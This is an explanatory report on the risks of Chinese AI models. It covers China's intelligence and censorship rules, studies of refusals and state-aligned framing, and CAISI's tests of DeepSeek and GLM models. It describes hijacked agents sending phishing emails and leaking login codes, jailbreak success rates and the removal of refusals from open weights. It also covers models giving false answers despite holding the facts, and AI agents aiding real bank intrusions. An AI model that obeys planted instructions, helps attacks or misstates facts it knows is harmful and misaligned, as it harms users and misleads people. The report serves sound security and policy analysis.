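Daum is right that, contrary to some popular accounts, Article 7 does not command every Chinese company to spy. The argument from Article 11 is weaker, because that article gives agencies one task without saying it is their only one, and "endangering security" can cover a great deal. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service notes that China's 2017 counter-espionage regulations included "fabricating or distorting facts" that endanger state security. In its view, Chinese officials apply such language to criticism of the country's human rights record. A foreign journalist's questions to a chatbot about Xinjiang could therefore interest an agency even on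 a fairly narrow reading of Article 11.

In his essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*, Daum accepted that nothing in his reading of the law prevents Chinese espionage or makes a direct request from a security agency easier to resist. He has also criticized other Chinese security laws. In Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023), he warned that the 2023 law's vague definition of espionage gives the authorities more latitude and would probably have a "chilling effect" on Chinese citizens who deal with foreigners.

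Cory responds to Daum by setting aside the limits of the duty. He argues that what matters in practice is that China has no independent judiciary to restrain the state and no transparency rule that would reveal when the state obtains data. He and Daum largely agree about the danger to users but differ over how much of it comes from Article 7. That question matters to lawyers and to governments drafting bans, but hardly at all to someone deciding whether to paste a confidential contract into a chatbot based in Hangzhou.

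### The party's hold over companies

The Chinese Communist Party can put pressure on a company without citing any of these laws. China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for party organisations to operate inside them. The party also controls regulators that technology companies depend on. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, is formally listed under the party's Central Committee, and Xi Jinping chairs the commission that governs it. Cory argues that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a decision by the regulator reflects regulatory policy, a party instruction or both.

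In November 2020, China halted the stock-market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in the world up to then. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech less than two weeks earlier. The authorities said that the rules had changed and that Ant might no longer qualify, and there were serious regulatory concerns about its lending. But a founder who saw how much official displeasure can harm a company would think hard before refusing a security agency's request for chat logs.

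The law review article *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking* (2025), which draws on interviews, argues that China's security laws serve partly as signals. It discusses powers such as export controls and investment screening, which China could exercise without a formal legal framework. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service similarly concludes that the Intelligence Law mostly gives official approval to the intelligence services' long-standing practices, including compelling citizens to cooperate. Repealing Article 7 would therefore change little for a Chinese developer.

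Chinese companies have commercial reasons to resist government demands. Proof that one of them had given foreign customers' chats to state security would damage its business abroad, and probably that of its Chinese competitors too. The government wants these companies to succeed overseas, so it has reason to use its power sparingly, or at least to keep any use of it secret.

### Known uses against technology companies

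Yahoo provides the clearest public example of a technology company giving a user's details to Chinese state security. In 2004, its Chinese business gave investigators account information that helped convict Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a description of a censorship order to a website abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The case predates the Intelligence Law by 13 years and involved an American company's subsidiary.

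The authorities have since used the newer rules against technology companies, though for different purposes. In December 2021, the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud, part of the group that makes Qwen, from a cybersecurity partnership for six months. The company had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software program, and had reported it to the software's American maintainers but not promptly to the ministry. In July 2022, the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the personal information law. The fine was for how Didi collected and handled data, not for refusing to give data to the state.

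The investigations of DeepSeek's app found no order from a security agency, but this offers limited reassurance because Chinese companies are not free to disclose such orders and do not routinely do so. Large American cloud companies regularly publish counts of the government requests they receive in each country. According to Cory, none of China's major platform companies operating in Southeast Asia does the same.

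## Censorship and party-line answers in Chinese models

Party-line answers from Chinese models are much better documented than access by Chinese intelligence. China's rules on political content list what a public chatbot must not produce, and a technical standard sets pass marks. These rules are far more explicit than the country's intelligence laws, which leave it unclear whether an agency could order a developer to alter a model. Anyone can also download the models and question them about Tiananmen Square. However, the measured rates of party-line answers depend heavily on what each study counts as censorship.

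### The rules and their pass marks

Since 15 August 2023, companies offering AI services to the public in mainland China have had to follow the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve virtues, including patriotism and harmony. It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, obscenity and false information. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model to correct it and report it to the authorities.

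Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, counts 611 services and 306 apps that had registered by November 2025.

The detailed tests come from TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, and many of the others, such as discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy breaches, would be familiar to a Western company. Developers must write three banks of test questions and should update them every month.

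| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 questions covering 17 political and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 questions, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" | 300 | At most 5% refused |

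The government kept these numbers when it turned the document into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it. CSET, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts.

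To pass the tests, a developer first rejects any source of training text in which more than 5% of the sampled material is "illegal and unhealthy", then filters the rest with keywords, automatic classifiers and spot checks by staff. Next, annotators prepare examples of acceptable answers to sensitive questions, and a second person reviews each one. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples, tests it with the question bank, adds examples where it fails and tests it again.

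The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company can't avoid this work by placing a filter between the model and the user. The third test limits refusals, and a model that declined every question about Chinese politics would fail it. The model therefore has to answer many of these questions without saying anything on the list of risks. Training it to give the official account is an obvious way to pass both tests.

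The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not clearly bind a company that only publishes weights for foreigners. But most developers want Chinese customers too, and maintaining a second, uncensored version would cost money. Under the 2024 document, companies building on someone else's model were also told to use one on file with the authorities. That gave developers a commercial reason to build the censorship into the weights themselves.

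### Filters, refusals and slanted answers

A filter is separate software that checks the user's prompt or the model's reply and blocks anything forbidden. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that sent 646 politically sensitive prompts, nearly all in Chinese, to DeepSeek-R1 through the company's API. Some prompts returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which came from software around the model. Testers can confirm that a filter is present by running the same prompt on the downloaded weights and checking whether they produce an answer.

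A self-hosted model runs without the developer's filter, except in Chinese products that run a model on a phone or other device. The national standard requires these products to include a keyword filter and update it whenever the device goes online.

Refusals can also come from the weights, and these remain when the model is self-hosted. To check for them, a tester can run the model on a disconnected machine and search its answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot". This test is impossible with a closed model, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that outsiders then cannot tell trained behaviour from external filtering.

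Slanted or false answers are harder to find than refusals because they look like ordinary answers. They also come from the model's weights, so they persist when users host the model themselves. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples of recent Chinese models repeating state narratives, changing the subject and leaving out information. Searching for refusal phrases misses all of these, so researchers instead check each answer against a list of facts, usually using another AI model as the judge. Because the judge is often an American model, good studies also compare its judgments with those of human readers.

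### Refusal rates in Chinese and English

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events censored on Chinese social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

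The results for accuracy were less clear-cut. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it omitted the key components of the correct one. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed this test, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models, but the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM also fell within that range, at about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. An error like this could be deliberate suppression or an ordinary mistake, and the measure cannot distinguish between them.

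Decades of censorship have removed material from the Chinese text that Chinese models learn from, but this does not seem to be the main reason they refuse more questions than non-Chinese models. When Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English, refusals fell, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The gap between the two groups of models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability does not explain it either.

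ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain the difference, and they do not claim to have proved that regulation was the cause. Still, the rules probably had some effect. The government publishes a test that requires refusals, and Pan and Xu cite official reports of a 2025 campaign in which companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

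The study is weaker evidence about current models because three of its four Chinese models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June of that year.

### Censorship inside R1's weights

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) found much higher censorship rates in DeepSeek-R1. The researchers wrote 30 English questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, drawn largely from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was two thirds, on the Great Leap Forward.

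Naseh and colleagues counted party-line answers as censorship, whereas Pan and Xu's refusal rate excluded them. The difference matters for R1, which refused outright only 2.7% of the prompts in a larger collection of 10,030 censored prompts. It gave stock answers favourable to China to the other 97.3%. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 skipped its usual step-by-step reasoning and replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

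The researchers kept only prompts that R1 censored in English, so the English rate was 100%. Translations of the same prompts triggered censorship 99.6% of the time in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The selection exaggerates how much more often censorship occurs in English than in Korean or Farsi, but the results show that the behaviour extends well beyond Chinese.

Censorship varied widely among DeepSeek's own models. The company also published six smaller models, made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, and these censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model behind R1, censored about 13%. R1 was already known to censor these prompts, so other models would probably censor a smaller share of them than of a fresh set.

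Adding censorship takes very little data. Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into a set of 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the result. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and to some on other Chinese subjects. Its scores in mathematics and science stayed close to those of a model trained without the 30 answers, so a buyer who checked only standard benchmarks would not have noticed the censorship.

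Hosting can also change a model's answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on Chinese subjects and found that R1's answers diverged from those of mostly Western comparison models, while those of a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. This is puzzling if the censorship is in the weights. One possible explanation is the template, the fixed text that a host places around every prompt. Naseh and colleagues undid R1's censorship for 97.86% of their prompts by adding a phrase that made the model start reasoning, and a host's template might accidentally have a similar effect. Users should therefore test the service they plan to use.

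### False answers from models that hold the facts

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked whether Chinese models lack the facts or suppress them. They generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, kept those that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of these for the main test. They compiled more than 1,500 reference facts from the answers of an American model, GPT-4.1-mini, and checked them with a second model.

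Three larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, all scored below 30 out of 100 for accuracy and completeness. These scores show that the problem extends to three developers and to models released in 2026. But the researchers selected questions that drew false answers, so the scores do not measure how such models handle a typical question about China.

The evidence for suppression is strong. A smaller Qwen3 model produced 26% of the reference facts over ten attempts at each question. After fine-tuning on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored topics, it produced 73%. That training could not have taught it the facts, so they must already have been in its weights. Qwen3-32B could also identify its own false answers almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini could, provided the prompt attributed them to another model.

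### Whether the slant is growing

CNAS claims that ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model". The most direct evidence on this is *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven Chinese and two Western open-weight models that can describe images. The study ran 21,708 trials, split evenly between Chinese and English, using material that included 200 photographs on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the Hong Kong protests.

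Yang and colleagues scored refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning answers that advance the government's official account, such as describing detention facilities in Xinjiang as vocational training centres. Across four generations of Qwen models, from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3.5, refusals fell while this framing increased. If the study had counted only refusals, Qwen would have appeared to be becoming more open.

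Framing was most common when the researchers asked the models to introduce a named subject, such as the Hong Kong activist Agnes Chow, without showing a picture. It appeared in 36.5% of those answers. Two AI judges scored every response, and both found more framing in the Chinese models, but one put the rate at 1.6 times the Western models' rate and the other at 3.2 times. Three human experts, who checked 200 responses, also found more framing in the Chinese models.

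This supports a narrower claim than the one CNAS makes. The four Qwen models all came from one company and had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. They also differed in size and partly in design, as well as in age. CAISI has measured party narratives in DeepSeek's models, but none of the academic studies described here tested Moonshot's Kimi. The shift in Qwen is still what one would expect from a standard that penalises too many refusals, and it makes censorship harder to notice, since a student who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

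### Attempts to train the bias out

In early 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, made the best-known attempt to remove the bias. It identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts in several languages and used them to retrain R1. It named the retrained model R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 and found no censored answers. They then compared its answers with those of the original R1, which they had made reason using their own method. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and o3, another OpenAI model, did so in 62.5%. These percentages need some caution because the researchers were comparing a rival method with their own. Still, a model can become willing to discuss a subject and get it wrong, as R1 1776 did when it described the dissident Qin Yongmin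 as a student leader of the 1989 protests.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) later tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with a program they built to find subjects a model avoids. It searches by supplying the opening words of the model's answers. The model resisted censorship as released, but party-line refusals returned in a quantized copy, which is compressed by storing each weight less precisely. Many people who run large models on their own machines use quantized copies, and a test of the full model doesn't establish that these are free of censorship.

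Rager and colleagues also found signs of censorship in DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model, one of the six that had answered nearly all of Naseh and colleagues' prompts. The results probably differ because Rager's team used a program designed to find hidden refusals, while Naseh's team asked ordinary questions. Some of the original training may persist in a derivative model without showing up in everyday use.

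Other researchers have edited the weights or adjusted the model's internal calculations while it runs. *Refusal Steering* used the second approach on an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then gave a balanced answer about young Chinese people's views of their political system. Casademunt and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on a standard set of general chat examples made Qwen3 more truthful, but fine-tuning on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made it less truthful. None of their methods eliminated false answers.

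An organisation with technical staff can therefore reduce the slant by fine-tuning the model, though it needs to test the fine-tuned model for accuracy as well as refusals. People who use a Chinese model through an ordinary app can't fine-tune it.

### Grok and the politics of other models

A common objection is that every model reflects its maker's politics. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Uren found this hilarious, but it made him wonder about Grok's answers on matters where Musk has something at stake. An owner's interests are evidently enough to distort a model, even where no Chinese law is involved.

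Western models can also absorb Chinese censorship without anyone intending it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Multi-part case study on China's media*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing when asked in Chinese than in English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence of bias in every model tested, using a classifier that recognised sanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' trials, asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of state-aligned framing, and the effect also appeared in the two Western models.

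The objection is right that buying an American model does not guarantee neutral answers, especially in Chinese. But this does not mean the biases are equally large. Pan and Xu found a wide gap between Chinese and American models even when they asked in English, and the gap was concentrated in subjects Beijing censors.

A legal requirement also makes the slant harder to avoid. Someone who distrusts Grok's answers about Musk can ask a competitor's model, whose developer has no obligation to favor him. Switching to a second Chinese model offers less protection, because Chinese developers that serve the domestic public all answer to the same regulator. It may still offer some, since the refusal rates Pan and Xu measured ranged from 10% to 60%.

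Chinese companies also have less choice than xAI about what to correct in their models. xAI is free to fix Grok when journalists ridicule its answers, but a Chinese company that learned its public chatbot was giving a frank account of the Tiananmen killings would have to report this to the authorities and retrain the model to stop.

The slant required by Chinese law is easier to test for because the government publishes much of the list of restricted subjects. A company can write test questions on Taiwan, Xinjiang and the party leadership before it adopts a model, whereas few buyers would have thought to test Grok on resurrection. But the effects can extend beyond the expected subjects. CrowdStrike's research, which Uren discusses, linked politically sensitive words to flaws in the code that DeepSeek writes. And when Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of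 the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

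## The US government's tests of DeepSeek: jailbreaks and hijacked agents

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek produced the best-known figures on the security of Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek's models were much more likely than American ones to obey instructions planted by an attacker, help with openly malicious requests and repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. Newer models have since replaced all the models it compared, and CAISI's later tests of Chinese models had more mixed results.

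### How CAISI ran the tests

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance in areas such as programming, science and mathematics, so at most six covered security.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's API. The results therefore don't reflect any filters DeepSeek adds in its own app. GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no downloadable weights, so CAISI must have reached them through a commercial service, where the developer can add checks around the model. The comparison is fair for a company deciding whether to host DeepSeek itself or pay for GPT-5, but less fair as a measure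 of how well each developer trained its model to be safe.

### Planted instructions

To test for agent hijacking, which CAISI also calls indirect prompt injection, the testers put agents to work in a simulated environment and planted instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed the planted instructions 12 times as often on average as agents running on American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or downloaded and ran malware.

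The absolute rates give a better idea of the danger. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, with similar gaps for phishing and running malware. The login-code rates differ by a factor of about nine, while CAISI's factor of 12 is an average for R1-0528.

Even a 4% rate gives limited protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If each planted email had an independent 4% chance of working, at least one of 20 would work 56% of the time. At 37%, at least one of five would work about 90% of the time. DeepSeek's agents were easier targets, but a company that gave an American model access to its inbox still needed other protection, such as having a person approve outgoing messages.

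### Malicious requests and party narratives

In the jailbreak test, CAISI made plainly harmful requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, while the American reference models responded to 8%. Ticong reports 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models, and describes DeepSeek's answers as detailed. CAISI's 94% is just below Ticong's range for DeepSeek, so Ticong's figures probably come from a different breakdown of the results.

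Developers can prepare for a well-known jailbreak. The 8% shows that the American companies had protected their models against this technique, but it is weak evidence of how well the models would have resisted a new one.

The claim that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many party narratives as American models needs the most qualification. Ticong reports that V3.1 aligned with misleading party talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models, so DeepSeek's rate in English was only about double. Naseh and colleagues found much higher censorship rates in R1, partly because they chose subjects that Chinese censors had already targeted.

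| 2025 test | DeepSeek model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out two-factor login codes when hijacked | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Responding to malicious requests under a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Party narratives in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Party narratives in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

### Newer Chinese models

CAISI's next two evaluations did not cover hijacking or jailbreaks. In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, much the same as R1-0528's, and 7% in English. It showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores are not comparable with those from September. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured only ability and cost.

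CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) again included security tests. The testers placed agents in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. They tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on each model in a trial round, then tested the ones that worked best against that model in new scenarios. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

A developer can train a model to recognise published attacks, so CAISI also used a program that searched for new ones tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American models. The test used one malicious task, one way of delivering the attack and five runs, so it supports only a rough ranking.

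GLM-5.2 also did well on 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, refusing most of them even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, and so less useful to an attacker.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were much weaker when a request had no openly malicious purpose. CAISI gave the model ten tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) for the engine that runs web code in Chrome. It never refused, even though each task could run to 300 turns. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese ones. When CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, that model's safeguards also did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

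The security gap has therefore narrowed, but unevenly. Zhipu has improved most clearly, on known hijacking attacks and openly malicious cyber requests. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, after security tests that compared it with models including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The 2025 figures are not a reliable description of current Chinese models, but DeepSeek may still lag behind Zhipu.

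The American models had one advantage in these tests, because CAISI ran them with the extra safeguards that their developers provide to the public, including separate programs that screen for dangerous subjects. It ran the Chinese models without them, as a self-hosting user would by default. CAISI warns that Zhipu's or DeepSeek's own API might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

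### National origin or low spending on safety

Zhipu and DeepSeek operate under the same Chinese laws, so the difference between their models is evidence that national origin is not the main cause of weak safeguards. Ticong also mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei produced with Zhejiang University. Huawei says this version blocks nearly all common threats. If that is roughly right, Chinese engineers knew how to fix the original model's weakness.

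The American networking company Cisco got a similar result in an earlier test. In early 2025, it ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and reported that R1 failed to block any of them. According to SecurityWeek, the attack succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models. The model at 96% was Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, so at least one American model was almost as easy to jailbreak as R1 in this test.

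Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) and distillation, may have compromised its safety mechanisms. Cisco did not test this hypothesis, since it compared finished models without varying how they were trained. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train o1, which resisted the attacks best, so that method alone can't explain DeepSeek's weakness. DeepSeek may instead have rushed to match its competitors and spent little time teaching its model to refuse harmful requests.

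OpenAI's gpt-oss suggests that open-weight models need not be this weak. If CAISI included it in the 2025 jailbreak test, its compliance rate was probably no higher than 12%, the top of Ticong's range for American models. CAISI included no European models, such as those from the French company Mistral, in either the 2025 comparison or the GLM-5.2 assessment, so its results don't show whether European open-weight models are closer to Llama or to gpt-oss.

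National origin could still have an indirect effect, because a developer with a small safety team may work first on the political refusals that China's safety standard requires. But the standard also covers many other risks, so it does not require developers to neglect crime. Low investment in safety seems the better explanation, although confirming it would require spending figures that developers rarely publish.

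Test results can be just as hard to find. Zhipu advertised GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI notes that the company reported no results of its own for agent security, safeguards or cyber capabilities. Zhipu may have kept such tests private or never run them. Without CAISI's evaluation, buyers could not have learned that the model resisted hijacking well, a result Zhipu had good reason to publicize.

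### Safeguards on a downloaded model

With a closed model, a malicious user has to find a jailbreak that works, and the developer can then block it or ban the account. Neither defence works once the user has downloaded the weights. The user can fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests, or edit the weights to suppress the internal pattern that leads it to refuse, a method CAISI calls abliteration.

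These changes cost very little compared with training the original model. Naseh and colleagues planted political censorship in a small Qwen model with only 30 examples, and teaching a model to stop refusing is a similar task. Only one person has to do it, because they can then publish the altered weights for everyone else. CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them.

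The gap between 94% and 8% is therefore a poor guide to what a determined criminal could do with each developer's open weights. Refusals still matter for casual misuse, such as a teenager asking a hosted chatbot for something dangerous, and for businesses whose customers try to make a support bot misbehave. They also delay some criminals, since not everyone who wants help with a crime knows how to run a large model.

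Resistance to hijacking is more durable because it protects the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it. A company that self-hosts GLM-5.2 keeps whatever resistance Zhipu trained into it, unless later fine-tuning weakens it. The hijacking rates should therefore matter more to buyers than the jailbreak rates. Governments worried about crime have to assume that someone will remove the refusals from any open-weight model.

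### The charge of a political mandate

Eric Hartford, a developer known for releasing models with their refusals removed, called the 2025 evaluation a "hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* and said its real purpose was control. He pointed out that the evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models.

CAISI had a political mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to look for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI. CAISI also says its tasks include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. When it released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested one company from one foreign country, so its data could not support such a broad conclusion.

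Lutnick also did not mention that CAISI had described its results as preliminary, a caveat that MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) nonetheless quotes one critic saying the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models.

But a political reason for testing DeepSeek does not make the measurements wrong. Hartford is right that CAISI found no backdoor, but CAISI's security findings were about a different problem, how easily outsiders could manipulate the models. Cisco had already found R1 very easy to jailbreak, although it sells security products and so had a commercial interest in the result. Anyone who doubts CAISI or Cisco can download R1 and try known jailbreaks on it.

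CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese models. Its 2025 evaluation found one American model 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English and that no public attack had hijacked GLM-5.2. An agency determined to make Chinese models look bad would probably not have announced any of these later results.

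A stronger objection is that CAISI keeps its hijacking benchmark and misuse questions private, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests exactly. The secrecy helps prevent developers from training their models on the questions, but it also means readers have to trust CAISI on some points. CAISI's independence is not secure. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026 that the White House was reining in the unit.

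### The South Korean bank breaches

Attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026 showed what an unskilled person could do with models like these. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches first came to light on 30 September. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed hacking at 16 financial companies, which exposed the personal information of about 100,000 people. Shinhan Bank reported that the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers had leaked.

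The American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) that it had identified infrastructure connected with the campaign. The attacker had left records of AI sessions on publicly accessible servers. The records showed that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool for penetration testing, in which a security tester breaks into a system to find its weaknesses.

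*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. In separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, an American model, instead of Anthropic's own models.

Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated, was asked what the AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do and replied, "All of it." He said the AI found weaknesses in websites and carried out SQL injection, an attack that makes a site run the attacker's commands on its database (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). If every available model had refused to help, this attacker would probably have failed.

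Stricter safeguards on DeepSeek's model alone might not have stopped the attacks. The attacker was already using two other models, one of them American, and could have moved more of the work to them. ARTEX's requests may also have looked legitimate. Professional testers routinely try SQL injection on their clients' websites, and a model cannot reliably check whether the bank has hired the person giving the instructions. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 similarly refused openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit.

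CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller of API access, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). The breaches are therefore also not an example of someone removing the safeguards from downloaded weights. The companies handling the requests could have monitored them and cut the attacker off, which is impossible when a criminal runs the weights on their own hardware. But a reseller makes this harder for DeepSeek, which may see only the reseller's account and not the customer behind it.

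ARTEX's developer has since made the tool closed-source and said there will be no more public versions, as The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports. People who already downloaded it can keep using their copies.

The banks could have prevented much of the damage whichever model the attacker used. Several of the intrusions came through supporting systems for employees or loan brokers, and Meyers attributed the attacker's success to "poor hygiene" on those systems. He warned that banks that tested only their central systems had left the others exposed. South Korea's chief financial regulator, Lee Eog-weon, admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

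## Political words in the prompt and flaws in the code

A coding model can harm its user without an attacker by writing software with security holes. In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 did this more often when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. In 2026, two other companies reported similar behaviour in newer Chinese models. The effect is probably real in at least some models, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest, and nobody has established the cause.

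### CrowdStrike's experiment

For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, including databases, web development and cryptography. They kept the tasks fixed and varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a model before the user's request. The plain version told R1 it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", which were all irrelevant to the task.

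The test used 121 settings. The published list of phrases fits that total if 13 settings named a particular organisation and the other 108 combined 12 contexts (such as a financial institution, an industrial control system or no context) with nine geopolitical options (such as Tibet, the United States, Islamic State or none). R1 attempted each task five times in each setting, giving 250 answers per setting and 30,250 overall. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so DeepSeek's own filters did not affect the answers.

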